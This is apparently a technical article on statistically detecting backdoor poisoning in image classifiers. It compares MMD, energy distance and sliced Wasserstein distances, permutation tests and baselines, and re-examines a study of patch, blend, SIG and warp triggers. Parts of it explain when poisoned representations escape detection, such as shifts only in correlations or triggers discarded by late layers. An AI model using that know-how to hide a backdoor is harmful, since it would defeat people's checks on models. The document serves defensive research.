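The squared distance between two clean vectors is a sum of 512 independent terms that average 2 each. The sum averages 1,024 with a standard deviation of 64, so the distance averages about 32 with a standard deviation of about 1. In one dimension, the distance averages 1.13 with a standard deviation of 0.85. Nearly all pairs in 512 dimensions are therefore about the same distance apart, and τ denotes this typical distance.

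Over such a narrow range, the square root is almost a straight line:

‖x−y‖ ≈ τ/2 + ‖x−y‖²/(2τ).

For a squared distance of 1,088, one standard deviation above average, the line gives 33 and the true distance is 32.98. When this approximation replaces each distance in the formula for ED², the constants cancel and only squared distances remain. That is the α = 2 version of energy distance, which responds only to means:

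ED² ≈ ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖²/τ.

In the example this is 1/32, or 0.031. The Gaussian kernel is also nearly a straight line over this range, which gives

MMD² ≈ exp(−τ²/(2σ²)) ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖²/σ².

With σ = τ = 32 this is 0.61/1,024, or 0.0006. The median bandwidth with 512 independent coordinates makes the kernel respond almost only to means, as a very large bandwidth does in one dimension.

A change in total variance is an exception. Clean pairs, poisoned pairs and mixed pairs then cluster around three different distances, and a single straight line no longer fits them all. Let v_P and v_Q be the sums of the coordinates' variances in the two distributions. For ED², the leading term of an expansion by Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension*, works out as

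ED² ≈ 2√(v_P + v_Q + ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖²) − √(2v_P) − √(2v_Q).

If every coordinate's variance rises from 1 to 1.5 and the means don't change, the total variance rises from 512 to 768 and the squared energy distance is 0.36.

### Differences that almost vanish

Chakraborty and Zhang (2019), in *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions*, show that when the dimension grows but the sample size stays fixed, ED detects only differences in means and in total variance. Zhu and Shao (2019), in *Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension*, show that permutation tests based on ED, or on MMD with a Gaussian or Laplace kernel, lose much of their power when two distributions have nearly the same means and total variance. If the covariances are also close, the tests detect a difference no more often than they would for two identical distributions. When the sample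 size also grows, but much more slowly than the dimension, the power falls to that level even if only the means and total variance are close.

This table applies five changes to the 512 independent normal coordinates:

| Change in the poisoned set | ED² | SW1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of one coordinate raised to 1 | 0.031 | 0.035 |
| Every variance raised to 1.5 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Half the variances raised to 1.5, the others lowered to 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.010 |
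| Correlation of 0.9 within each of 256 pairs of coordinates | 0.006 | 0.018 |
| Every coordinate −1 or +1 instead of normal | 0.000007 | 0.0007 |

Raising half the variances and lowering the other half changes every coordinate as much as raising them all, but the total variance stays at 512 and ED² is about 180 times smaller. With 500 samples in each set, this ED² is only about half a standard deviation of the estimate's noise. For the strong correlations, ED² is about one and a half standard deviations.

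Replacing every normal coordinate with −1 or +1 is a drastic change. In one dimension it gives an ED² of 0.20 and an SW1 of 0.54, but in 512 dimensions both are close to zero. ED² is small because the distances between pairs of points barely change. SW1 is small because each projection is a weighted sum of 512 independent coordinates, which is close to normal by the central limit theorem even when every coordinate is −1 or +1.

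Changes in association alone are a realistic concern, because *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) shows that poisoned training data can change the associations between features of generated images while leaving the distribution of each feature the same.

### How many samples bring the power back?

Ramdas and colleagues prove that ED and Gaussian-kernel MMD detect a difference in means in high dimensions with as much power as tests designed specifically for means, even though they can in principle detect other differences too.

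Yan and Zhang find that whether MMD detects those other differences depends on how fast the total number of samples N grows relative to the dimension d. If N grows more slowly than √d, MMD detects differences in means and total variance. If N grows faster than that but more slowly than d^(3/2), MMD also detects differences in covariances. Up to d^(7/2), it mainly detects differences in the first four moments, which include skewness and the heaviness of tails. Their results also cover energy distance.

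For d = 512, √d is about 23 and d^(3/2) is about 11,600, so an analyst with 1,000 photographs might hope to detect changes in covariance but not changes in the shape of individual coordinates. But these are growth rates, and the number of samples actually needed can be many times larger. In the example with coordinates of −1 or +1, the analyst needs about 280,000 samples in each set, or 24 times d^(3/2), for ED² to reach one standard deviation of its noise.

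Gao and Shao reach a more optimistic conclusion for moderately high dimensions, where the sample size is large relative to d. They divide the estimated MMD² by an estimate of its standard deviation and show that the resulting test can detect differences in means, variances, covariances and higher-order features with high power. Their theory does not require the data to follow a particular model, whereas Yan and Zhang assume that each vector is a linear mixture of independent variables. The two results are compatible because they apply to different sample sizes relative to d.

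### How many dimensions do the representations really have?

All these calculations rely on the coordinates being independent or only weakly dependent. In a trained network, many coordinates may respond to the same image features, so a representation with 512 coordinates can behave as if it had far fewer.

One way to measure this for normally distributed data is to divide the squared total variance by the sum of the squared entries of the covariance matrix. The result is the number of independent coordinates with equal variances that would give the same relative spread in squared distances. It is 512 for 512 such coordinates, but only about 4 if every pair of them has a correlation of 0.5. Distances then vary widely between pairs of points, the straight-line approximation fails, and ED and MMD can respond to differences in shape again. Yan and Zhang's assumptions explicitly exclude equal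 correlation between all coordinates.

An analyst can check which situation applies by computing the pairwise distances between clean representations. If the standard deviation of these distances is only a few percent of their mean, ED and MMD will respond mostly to means and total variance. If the standard deviation is a third of the mean, the theory for weakly dependent coordinates is of little use for that layer.

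Experiments on real representations are fairly encouraging. Bischoff and colleagues passed ImageNet photographs through InceptionV3, an image classifier, and compared the resulting 2,048-coordinate vectors. SW2 and MMD were both larger between photographs of dogs and photographs of other subjects than between two sets of the same kind. They also separated real photographs from computer-generated ones with relatively few samples. However, a network trained to tell dogs from other subjects probably gives them different means, and differences in means are the easiest to detect. The experiments don't show that the distances would detect a trigger that changed only correlations or the shapes of distributions.

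### Why random directions dilute a difference

If two distributions differ along only one direction, SW1 averages over many directions in which the difference is very small. In 512 dimensions, half of all random directions lie within 1.7 degrees of perpendicular to the first axis. If one distribution is shifted by 1 along that axis, the projected shift is 0.2 or more in fewer than one random direction in 100,000.

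Haouchat, Ducotterd and colleagues (2026), in *MSW*, cite a general bound for the order-2 version:

SW2 ≤ W2/√d,

where W2 is the ordinary Wasserstein distance of order 2. For the shifted coordinate, W2 is 1 and SW2 is exactly 1/√512, or 0.044. The loss is much less serious for a difference spread over many coordinates. If the trigger shifts all 512 coordinates by 1, the whole shift has length 22.6 and SW1 is 0.80, close to its value in one dimension.

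Bischoff and colleagues found that 100 directions gave a stable estimate of SW2 even in 1,000 dimensions. This stability does not offset the dilution, because the distance shrinks along with the numerical error.

Sampling error does not shrink in this way. SW1 averages 0.08 between two clean sets of 500, and the shift of 1 adds only about 0.008. Using more directions can still increase a test's power, because sampling errors along different directions partly cancel, but it doesn't increase the population SW1.

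### What happened in experiments with 5 to 1,000 dimensions?

Bischoff and colleagues compared SW2, MMD and a classifier two-sample test on synthetic data. For the classifier test, they trained a small neural network to tell which of two sets a sample came from, then measured its accuracy on samples it had not seen. They did this five times, leaving out a different fifth of the data each time. With sets of equal size, an accuracy of 0.5 means the network cannot tell the sets apart, and 1 means it separates them completely.

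They first varied the sample size from 50 to 4,000. When they compared a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians with a single Gaussian of the same mean and covariance, all three measures became stable by about 1,000 samples. At 50 samples, none could reliably tell this comparison from one between two samples of the same mixture. The classifier scored about 0.5 for both comparisons, and SW2 and MMD were above zero for both. Detecting a shift of 1 in the first coordinate of a ten-dimensional Gaussian took fewer samples, and eight were enough when they shifted all ten coordinates.

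They then fixed the sample size at 10,000 and increased the dimension from 5 to 1,000, again shifting only the first coordinate by 1. As the dimension grew, SW2 with 100 directions and MMD with a bandwidth of 10 stopped showing a visible difference between shifted and unshifted data. The classifier still showed one at every dimension. When they shifted all the coordinates, SW2 did much better, as expected from the geometry.

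The result for MMD partly reflects the fixed bandwidth. In 1,000 dimensions, the median distance is about 45, so with σ = 10 the kernel value for a typical pair is about 0.00005. The population MMD² falls from about 0.009 in 5 dimensions to 5 × 10⁻⁷ in 1,000, which looks like zero on a graph. But with 10,000 samples in each set, the unbiased estimate for two identical distributions has a standard deviation of only 5 × 10⁻⁹, by a rough calculation, so a permutation test would probably still have detected the shift easily. The experiment therefore shows that the raw MMD value can become uninformative in high dimensions, but it doesn't show that a test based on MMD would have failed.

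By contrast, the accuracy of the best possible classifier for this shift stays at 69 percent in any number of dimensions, because the classifier can ignore the coordinates that don't differ.

### What the layer has already discarded

If a layer produces the same distribution of vectors for two different sets of images, every distance between those representations is zero. Changing the kernel or adding samples cannot recover information that the layer has discarded.

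Haouchat and colleagues tested this limit by adding faint patterns to photographs. They compared their own measure, MSW, which applies a sliced Wasserstein distance to local patterns of pixels, with two measures that use representations from pretrained networks. Fréchet Inception distance (FID) fits a Gaussian to each set of Inception representations and compares the two Gaussians. CMMD computes a Gaussian-kernel MMD on representations from CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. For each measure, they looked for the weakest change it detected in at least 80 percent of runs with 500 images per set. The strengths below are on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

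| Change to the photographs | FID | CMMD | MSW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise on faces | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.0005 |
| Grey checkerboard | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.005 |
| Red-green checkerboard | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Smooth shading | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

MSW detected much weaker noise and checkerboards, although CMMD was better at detecting smooth shading. In a separate test with a faint red-green checkerboard on ImageNet photographs, FID failed at every sample size, while MSW succeeded in every run with at least 128 images. One reason is that the networks behind FID and CMMD resize their inputs, which removed more than half the strength of this pattern. Haouchat and colleagues also argue that training networks to recognise objects or match captions does not require them to keep such details.

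These results are a reason not to look for a trigger with an unrelated, clean network, because a faint trigger might barely change that network's representations. The backdoored network must respond to the trigger, since the trigger changes its prediction. But a late layer may keep little besides the evidence for "airplane", which would make the representations of poisoned frogs and clean airplanes similar there. An earlier layer might still distinguish them.

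### Grouping, reducing and classifying

One remedy is to compute ED² separately for each coordinate and add the results. This is equivalent to replacing the Euclidean distance between vectors with the l1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between their coordinates. In the example with coordinates of −1 or +1, the 512 coordinates contribute about 0.2 each, for a total of about 105. The standard deviation of this total for two clean sets of 500 is about 0.08, so the summed version easily detects a difference that ordinary ED misses.

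The sum misses differences that affect only the relationships between coordinates. It is zero for the 256 correlated pairs because each coordinate on its own is still normal with variance 1. Zhu and Shao show that the l1 test loses power when each coordinate has the same distribution in both datasets, and has no useful power with few samples when every pair of coordinates also has the same joint distribution. Chakraborty and Zhang propose distances that can detect differences within small groups of coordinates and take computing time that grows linearly with the dimension. Putting each correlated pair in its own group would reveal the change, but an analyst may not know which coordinates belong together.

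The analyst can also reduce the dimension before computing a distance, for instance with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. In the shifted-coordinate example, reducing 512 dimensions to 8 would make the shift stand out by roughly eight times as many standard deviations, if the shift survives the reduction. But if the analyst chooses directions by their variance on clean photographs, the reduction will remove the effect of a trigger that acts along a low-variance direction.

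The analyst can search for informative directions with a max-sliced distance or a learned kernel instead of fixing the directions in advance. A classifier two-sample test also searches for them, but it has to learn from the samples which coordinates matter. In the 512-dimensional example, a simple classifier based on the difference between the means of 400 training samples from each set would be about 60 percent accurate on new samples, compared with the best possible 69 percent. With less training data, its accuracy could fall close to 50 percent. Bischoff and colleagues found scores of about 0.5 in a case where the best possible accuracy was 0.65, either because there were too few samples or because the neural network was too small. A score near 0.5 may therefore mean that the sets are similar or that the classifier is poor.

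Conversely, the classifier's accuracy can approach 1 for differences that seem minor. A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation in one coordinate allows an accuracy of at most 0.55, but the same shift in each of 512 independent coordinates allows up to 0.998. Once accuracy reaches 1, it can't show which of two differences is larger. Bischoff and colleagues fitted two models to images of the handwritten digit 1, and the classifier scored 1.0 against real images for both, although one model's images looked clearly better.

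Classifiers also take longer to run. In the experiment with up to 1,000 dimensions, the classifier took about 1,500 seconds, compared with 80 for MMD and 1.5 for SW2.

Bischoff and colleagues also describe a failure caused by near-duplicates across the two sets. A classifier can memorise the label of one copy and give the same label to the other, which can push its score below 0.5. This matters for backdoors because clean and triggered versions of the same photograph could have nearly identical representations at some layers. An analyst who uses both versions should put them both in the training data or both in the test data.

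## How can one tell whether a measured distance is large?

Even two sets of clean airplane photographs almost always give an estimated distance above zero. If both sets have n samples and come from the same distribution, the biased estimate of MMD² averages

(2/n)(k(x,x) − E k(X,X')).

This average is the sampling floor. ED² has a similar floor, (2/n)E‖X−X'‖. The floor for SW1 has no such simple formula, but it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

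### How many samples does rare poison require?

Suppose k(x,x) = 1, the kernel value for two clean photographs averages 0.5, and MMD² between the clean distribution P and the distribution R of poisoned samples is 0.5. The floor is then 1/n. A poisoned fraction ε adds 0.5ε² to this floor, because MMD² scales with ε².

| Poisoned fraction | Added by the poison | Floor with n = 500 | n at which the two are equal |
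|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.005 | 0.002 | 200 |
| 1% | 0.00005 | 0.002 | 20,000 |

These numbers are illustrative. An analyst can estimate the average clean score from clean photographs, but needs some poisoned samples to estimate MMD²(P,R) and must otherwise guess it.

For large samples and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, a test's critical value is between about 1 and 3.8 times the floor. It is near 3.8 times the floor if the kernel features of clean photographs vary mainly in one direction, and near the floor itself if they vary about equally in many. For ε = 0.01, the average estimate reaches the critical value at about 57,000 samples per set if the features vary in one direction, and at about 4,900 if they vary equally in 100.

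For SW1, the poison's contribution is proportional to ε and the floor is proportional to 1/√n. With any of the three distances, detecting poison that is ten times rarer therefore requires about a hundred times as many samples.

The unbiased estimates of MMD² and ED² remove the floor, so they vary around zero when both sets come from the same distribution. Haouchat and colleagues do the same for a squared order-2 sliced distance. They split each image set into blocks, measure the distances between blocks from different sets, and subtract the distances between blocks from the same set. In 1,000 comparisons of sets from the same distribution, their corrected distance averaged within 0.1 standard deviations of zero at every set size from 8 to 8,192. The Fréchet Inception distance, which lacks this correction, averaged 9 to 115 standard deviations above zero.

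### The permutation test

According to *A Kernel Two-Sample Test for Functional Data* (2020), the critical value for MMD has no closed-form expression, so analysts usually estimate it by shuffling. For 500 clean and 500 suspect photographs, the procedure is:

1. Compute the distance between the two sets.
2. Put all 1,000 vectors in one pool, shuffle them, and deal them into two new sets of 500.
3. Compute the distance between the new sets with the same kernel, bandwidth, scaling and projection directions.
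4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 999.
5. Count the shuffled distances that are at least as large as the original one, add 1, and divide by 1,000. The result is the p-value.

If 12 of the 999 shuffled distances are at least as large as the original, the p-value is 13/1,000, or 0.013. Following Zhu and Shao's definition of the test, the calculation adds 1 to both counts because the original arrangement is one of the possible shuffles. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the analyst reports a difference if the p-value is 0.05 or less.

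The test works because, if all 1,000 photographs are independent draws from one distribution, the original division into two sets is statistically equivalent to any shuffled one. The original distance is then equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 distances, so it is in the top 50 at most 5 percent of the time. This holds for any dimension, sample size or distance formula, so the argument applies to MMD, ED and SW1.

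Several of the earlier complications also don't affect the result of a permutation test. Taking a square root, or summing the differences in SW1 instead of averaging them, leaves the ranking of the shuffles unchanged. With sets of equal size, the biased and unbiased estimates of MMD² give the same p-value.

Shuffling takes less computation than it might seem. *Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data* (2021) points out that the kernel values for all pairs stay the same, so each shuffle only requires new averages of those values. For SW1, the analyst can project and sort the pooled vectors once per direction, then recompute the gap between the two cumulative curves after each shuffle. *Kernel Mean Estimation by Marginalized Corrupted Distributions* (2021) uses 1,000 shuffles. With about that many, a p-value near 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.007, so a result close to the cut-off needs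 more shuffles.

Faster alternatives exist for very large samples. *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2025) modifies the MMD statistic so that it follows a standard normal distribution in large samples when the two distributions are equal. The analyst can then look up the critical value, though the test loses a little power.

With any test, it makes sense to run the whole procedure on pairs of clean sets and count the false alarms. Haouchat and colleagues did this for their test, which exchanges blocks of images between the sets instead of shuffling single images. The test raised false alarms in 533 of 10,000 runs, close to the intended 5 percent.

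### What breaks the test

Using the same photographs with and without the trigger violates the assumption that the two sets are independent. Suppose a layer has one coordinate, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 on clean photographs, and the trigger adds 0.05 to it for every photograph. With 500 photographs, each in both versions, SW1 is exactly 0.05. Ordinary shuffling puts different photographs in the two sets and gives an SW1 of about 0.08 on average, so the test fails to detect the shift even though it is the same for every photograph.

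The analyst can fix this by keeping the pairs together and tossing a coin for each photograph to decide whether its two versions swap sets. Under these swaps, SW1 averages about 0.02 and can't exceed 0.05, so the p-value from 999 rounds is almost certain to be 0.001. But this paired test only establishes that the trigger, a white square, has some effect on the representation, and it probably has some effect in a clean network too.

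Repeated inputs cause the opposite error. Suppose each set of 500 contains ten almost identical crops of each of 50 photographs. The sets then vary as much as sets of 50, but shuffling the crops individually scatters them across both sets and makes the shuffled distances too small. A test that compares the means of one coordinate would raise a false alarm about 54 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. Shuffling whole photographs, with all ten crops kept together, avoids this error, as does keeping only one crop of each photograph.

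A third mistake is to try several bandwidths and test only the one that gives the largest distance. The bandwidth is then tuned to the original division but not to the shuffled ones, which makes the original distance look more unusual than it is. The analyst can avoid this by choosing the bandwidth on separate photographs, as with learned kernels, by repeating the search in every shuffle, or by using a rule that ignores which set each photograph came from. One such rule sets the bandwidth to the median pairwise distance in the combined sample, which shuffling doesn't change.

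### Testing many layers

Choosing a layer after seeing the results is a mistake because it raises the chance of a false alarm. If an analyst tests 20 layers at a 5 percent false-alarm rate and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Layers of one network usually give related results, so the true figure is probably lower, but it can still be far above 5 percent.

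The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the cut-off by the number of tests. With 20 layers, a p-value must be 0.0025 or less. That takes at least 399 shuffles, because the smallest p-value 399 shuffles can give is 1/400.

Bonferroni's correction is too strict when the layers give nearly the same information. A less strict method uses the same shuffles for every layer, so that a photograph's representations at all 20 layers move together. The analyst puts the layers' distances on a common scale, takes the largest, and compares it with the largest from each shuffle. If all 20 layers were identical, this would be the same as a single test at 5 percent. Haouchat and colleagues combine six statistics in this way, dividing each by its root-mean-square value over the shuffles. The method can also combine several bandwidths, or MMD, ED and SW1.

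### Within-class and between-class baselines

A p-value doesn't measure how far apart the two sets are. Bischoff and colleagues note that the absolute values of these distances are hard to interpret, so they compare each one with the distance between two samples of real data.

For the airplane example, the within-class baseline is the distance between the representations of two separate sets of clean airplane photographs. It measures how much distance arises from sampling alone, and repeating the measurement with new photographs shows how much that distance varies. The between-class baseline is the distance between the representations of clean airplanes and those of another clean class, such as frogs. Comparing the clean-to-poisoned distance with this baseline shows whether the trigger changes the representations as much as a change of object would.

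The ratio of a measured distance to the within-class baseline is a poor measure of size, because the baseline shrinks as the sample grows. If SW1 is 0.08 between two clean sets of 500 photographs and 0.2 between clean and poisoned sets of that size, the ratio is 2.5. With 50,000 photographs in each set, the within-class distance falls to about 0.008 while the clean-to-poisoned distance stays close to its population value, so the ratio rises above 20 although the network hasn't changed. The ratio is even less useful for unbiased estimates of MMD² or ED², because their baseline averages zero and can be negative.

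The between-class baseline approaches a fixed value as the sample grows, so it is a better unit of size. For unbiased estimates, the analyst can divide the distance between clean and poisoned samples by the between-class distance. For SW1, subtracting the within-class value from both distances first can overcorrect. In the earlier 512-dimensional example, a shift of length 5 raised SW1 from 0.08 to about 0.2. Subtracting gives about 0.12, but the population value is 0.18.

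The between-class baseline also depends on which classes the analyst picks. Haouchat and colleagues compared all 91 pairs from 14 classes of photographs. For the methods they compared with their own, they set the threshold using distances between two sets of the same class. Their pixel-based distance separated every pair except cars and trucks, and most of the other difficult pairs were also two kinds of vehicle. An analyst could make the same poisoned set of airplanes look more or less extreme by comparing airplanes with birds or with trucks. With ten classes, the analyst can easily compute all nine comparisons and report their range.

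Neither baseline separates the trigger's effect from that of other changes. A useful third baseline is a set of photographs with a harmless patch of the same size, such as a grey square. If the grey square moves the representations as far as the white trigger does, the distance isn't specific to the backdoor.

### Keeping the measurements comparable

A baseline is useful only if the analyst computes it in the same way as the main distance, with the same sample sizes. In the example at the start of this section, the floor of the biased MMD² is 0.002 for 500 against 500 and 0.011 for 500 against 50. To compare values, the analyst can draw random subsets of equal size from the larger set and average the results. The permutation test doesn't need this as long as every shuffle keeps the original sizes, and discarding data would only weaken the test.

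If the analyst divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, that standard deviation should be computed from clean photographs and kept fixed. Suppose half of a combined sample is poisoned and the trigger shifts one coordinate by 10 clean standard deviations. The combined sample's standard deviation is 5.1 times the clean one, so dividing by it reduces the shift to about 2. Haouchat and colleagues also take their scales from a fixed reference set, which makes the values comparable between experiments. Their significance test uses different weights, which adapt to the data.

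Rescaling by the clean standard deviation can cause problems in networks with ReLU, because a coordinate may be zero for every clean photograph and become active only when the trigger is present. Dividing by that coordinate's clean standard deviation, which is zero, will fail, and dropping constant coordinates will remove the clearest sign of the backdoor. Setting a minimum standard deviation avoids both problems.

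The bandwidth can also come from clean data. In *Robust-by-Design Distributional Learning from Contaminated Samples*, Gligić and Farahi (2026) trained image generators on 10,000 images, 60 percent of which came from the wrong source. They checked 1,000 of the images and set the bandwidth σ to the median distance among those they confirmed as target data, so contamination could not affect it. They still describe the systematic choice of bandwidth as an open problem.

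For a permutation test, the clean photographs used to set the bandwidth or scaling should not be part of the two sets under comparison. If they are, the bandwidth or scaling depends on the original division, which is then no longer comparable with the shuffled ones. Setting aside a few hundred clean photographs for setting the bandwidth or scaling solves this.

Gligić and Farahi also address mismatches between the reference photographs and the clean part of a suspect set, such as those caused by different cameras. Their method combines a rough score for every sample with correct labels for a small random subset to estimate MMD² for the clean part alone. They tested it in a two-dimensional simulation where the clean parts of both sets had the same distribution. They used 400 samples in each set and labelled 80 of them. As they increased the contaminated share from 0 to 60 percent, ordinary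 MMD² rose, while the corrected estimate stayed close to the value from perfect labels. They have not tested the method systematically in high dimensions, and it requires someone who can recognise poisoned samples on inspection.

For SW1, the analyst should use the same projection directions for the baselines and the main distance, which cancels part of the error from using only finitely many directions. Repeating the calculation with new directions shows how large that error is.

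Variation between repeated runs measures different things, depending on what changes from one run to the next. Bischoff and colleagues report means and standard deviations over five random draws of the data, which show the effect of sampling. Recomputing the sliced Wasserstein distance on the same photographs with five sets of directions shows only numerical error. Neither shows how much the result would change if the attacker trained the network again from a different random starting point. A claim about a type of backdoor needs several trained networks, because even 50,000 photographs passed through one network provide evidence only about that network.

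### Significance, size and consequence

With enough samples, a test will detect differences that don't matter. Suppose a different image-compression setting shifts one normally distributed coordinate by 0.02 standard deviations. With 500 photographs in each set, a test of the means would almost certainly miss the shift. With 100,000 in each set, the same shift is about 4.5 standard errors, and the p-value is typically around 0.00001.

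A large p-value doesn't show that two sets are the same, because the test may have had too few samples to detect a difference. When Haouchat and colleagues slightly blurred photographs of faces, the Fréchet Inception distance needed 256 images per set to detect the blur reliably, a kernel distance on CLIP representations needed 128, and their own distance needed 8. An analyst can measure the power of a backdoor test in the same way, by adding known poisoned samples to clean sets and counting how often the test detects them.

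Even a large distance may have little effect on the network's output, because MMD, ED and SW1 do not take into account how the rest of the network uses the representations. Suppose it computes its score for "airplane" as w·x, where x is the representation and w is a fixed vector. Moving every representation by 10 at right angles to w leaves that score unchanged, while moving it by 0.5 along w may change the predicted label.

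In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) found a case where larger distances did not go with worse failures. They trained five detectors to tell ChatGPT's answers from human ones and tested them on text from five other language models. They also measured how far each model's text was from ChatGPT's in the representations of DeBERTa, a language model, and expected the detectors to do worst on the models whose text was farthest away.

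The six rank correlations between distance and loss of accuracy (three distances on each of two collections of questions) were all negative, from −0.30 to −0.44. For example, text from the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B was closer to ChatGPT's than text from Llama-3.1-8B was, but one detector lost about twice as much accuracy on the Qwen text. Baidya and colleagues suggest that nearby text may be harder for detectors to classify.

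The evidence for that explanation is weak. Only one of the six correlations had a p-value below 0.05, and at 0.027 it would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for six tests. Each correlation was also calculated from 25 combinations of detector and model as if they were separate observations, although they had only five different distance values among them. The distances were the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the Wasserstein-2 distance and the Fréchet distance, all computed after fitting Gaussians, so the result doesn't directly concern MMD, ED or SW1. But it shows that an analyst can't assume a larger distance means a more serious failure.

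If poisoned samples are available, the analyst can measure a backdoor's effect directly by counting how many of them the network labels "airplane".

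## What do the three distances show for clean and poisoned representations?

In an early, detailed study of small image classifiers, Xia and colleagues planted backdoors in VGG-11 and VGG-16, which are plain stacks of layers, and in ResNet-18 and PreActResNet-18, which add shortcuts that skip layers. Each network learned one of four triggers: a patch, a blended-in image, an added signal called SIG, or a warp. They trained each network on images from either CIFAR-10 or CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They sorted the CelebA faces into eight classes by three yes-or-no attributes (heavy makeup, a slightly open mouth and a smile) and shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels.

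The comparison covers 96 cases, one for each combination of two datasets, four triggers, four networks and three layers. In every case, the network assigned both the clean and the poisoned test images to the target class. Each distance is an average over random sets of 500 images.

Their kernel for MMD is a mixture of Gaussians with different bandwidths. The largest MMD² they report is 4.82. MMD² cannot exceed 2k(x,x), so k(x,x) must be at least 2.41 for this kernel. An MMD² of 1 in their tables is therefore at most about a fifth of the possible maximum.

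### From distances to ranks

The raw values differ greatly in scale between metrics, layers and networks, so Xia and colleagues ranked each clean-to-poisoned distance against two baselines at the same layer. The first is the distance within the target class. The second is the distance from the target class to the nearest other class, which is the smallest of nine distances on CIFAR-10.

The clean-to-poisoned distance gets rank 1 if it is the smallest of the three numbers and rank 3 if it is the largest. Averaging the ranks for MMD, ED and SW1 gives what Xia and colleagues call the average relative ordering. In all 96 cases, every metric put the poisoned samples further from the clean ones than two clean sets of the same class were from each other, so no rank is below 2. The average can then take only four values:

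- 3.00 if all three metrics exceed the between-class baseline;
- 2.67 if two do;
- 2.33 if one does;
- 2.00 if none does.

Xia and colleagues report that 69.8 percent of the averages were 3.00 and 95.8 percent were above 2.00. They conclude that the differences are large at all three layers. The 95.8 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because an average above 2.00 requires only one metric to exceed the baseline. In all four cases with an average of 2.33, that metric was SW1.

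Counting the 288 individual comparisons in the paper's appendix gives a clearer picture. The clean-to-poisoned distance exceeded the between-class baseline in 247 of them, or 86 percent. That includes all 144 comparisons on CelebA but only 103 of 144 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 results also depend strongly on the layer:

| CIFAR-10 layer | MMD exceeds the baseline | ED exceeds it | SW1 exceeds it |
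|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest of the three | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 6 of 16 |
| Middle | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Last | 8 of 16 | 5 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

At the last layer, only half of the 48 comparisons exceeded the baseline. Measured by MMD and ED, poisoned samples at that layer were more often closer to clean airplanes than the nearest other class was. One would expect this if late layers keep mainly the evidence for the predicted class.

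### Where the metrics agree and disagree

These four CIFAR-10 cases show the raw values behind the ranks:

| Case | Metric | Within class | Clean to poisoned | Nearest other class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, warp, middle layer | MMD² | 0.01 | 1.49 | 0.43 |
| | ED² | 4 | 2,216 | 380 |
| | SW1 | 5 | 1,037 | 203 |
| PreActResNet-18, SIG, last layer | MMD² | 0.01 | 2.22 | 2.60 |
| | ED² | 8 | 10,011 | 12,498 |
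| | SW1 | 7 | 75 | 375 |
| ResNet-18, warp, last layer | MMD² | 0.02 | 1.03 | 1.21 |
| | ED² | 22 | 2,669 | 4,732 |
| | SW1 | 24 | 610 | 61 |
| ResNet-18, patch, last layer | MMD² | 0.01 | 1.85 | 1.06 |
| | ED² | 20 | 7,626 | 3,794 |
| | SW1 | 26 | 87 | 109 |

All three metrics put the poisoned samples well beyond the nearest other class in the VGG-11 case, but none does in the PreActResNet-18 case. For the warp in ResNet-18, the clean-to-poisoned distance is below the between-class distance by MMD and ED but ten times the between-class distance by SW1. For the patch in the same network, MMD² and ED² are well above the between-class distance, and SW1 is below it. An analyst who used only SW1 would conclude that the warp disturbed this layer far more than the patch did, while one who used MMD or ED would conclude the reverse.

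The ranks also ignore the size of the differences. At the last layer of VGG-16 with the warp, MMD² is 3.98 between clean and poisoned samples and 3.96 between classes, yet this gets rank 3, just as a fivefold difference would. The table gives no standard deviations, so we can't tell whether another 500 images would reverse the order.

### Why every CelebA average was 3.00

Xia and colleagues note that CelebA gave higher averages than CIFAR-10. Much of this difference may come from the baseline used for comparison, which is the distance to the nearest other class. In VGG-16, MMD² between clean and poisoned samples at the last layer is almost the same on the two datasets (3.27 to 3.98 on CIFAR-10, depending on the trigger, and 3.31 to 4.13 on CelebA), but the distance to the nearest other class is about 4 on CIFAR-10 and only about 1.6 on CelebA.

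The poisoned samples moved about as far in the CelebA VGG-16 network as in the CIFAR-10 one, but the average rank was 3.00 for every trigger on CelebA and between 2.33 and 2.67 on CIFAR-10. Two CelebA classes can differ in a single attribute, such as whether the person is smiling, so a nearby class is easy to find, whereas CIFAR-10 classes are different kinds of object.

In the two ResNets, the between-class distance only partly explains the difference between CelebA and CIFAR-10. For the patch in ResNet-18, the last-layer MMD² between clean and poisoned samples is 3.61 on CelebA and 1.85 on CIFAR-10, while the between-class values are similar, at 1.18 and 1.06.

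### Three metrics are not three independent witnesses

Energy distance (ED) is an MMD with a particular kernel, so an average over the three metrics doesn't combine three independent results. In layers with thousands of activations, both MMD and ED may respond mostly to the gap between means. On CIFAR-10, MMD and ED were on the same side of the between-class baseline in 45 of 48 cases, while MMD and SW1 were on the same side in only 26. Of the 21 CIFAR-10 cases with an average of 2.67, 18 had MMD and ED above the baseline and SW1 below it. Because MMD and ED are so closely related, those 18 cases are closer to an even split than to a two-to-one majority.

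The ED² values are also doubtful because they are so large. For SIG on CelebA, ED² at the last layer of ResNet-18 is 31,957. ED² is at most twice the average distance between a clean and a poisoned representation, so that average would have to be at least about 16,000. In the usual ResNet-18 for images of this size, the layer has 8,192 activations, so the two representations would differ by roughly 177 per activation. That is implausibly large for a network that normalises its activations during training.

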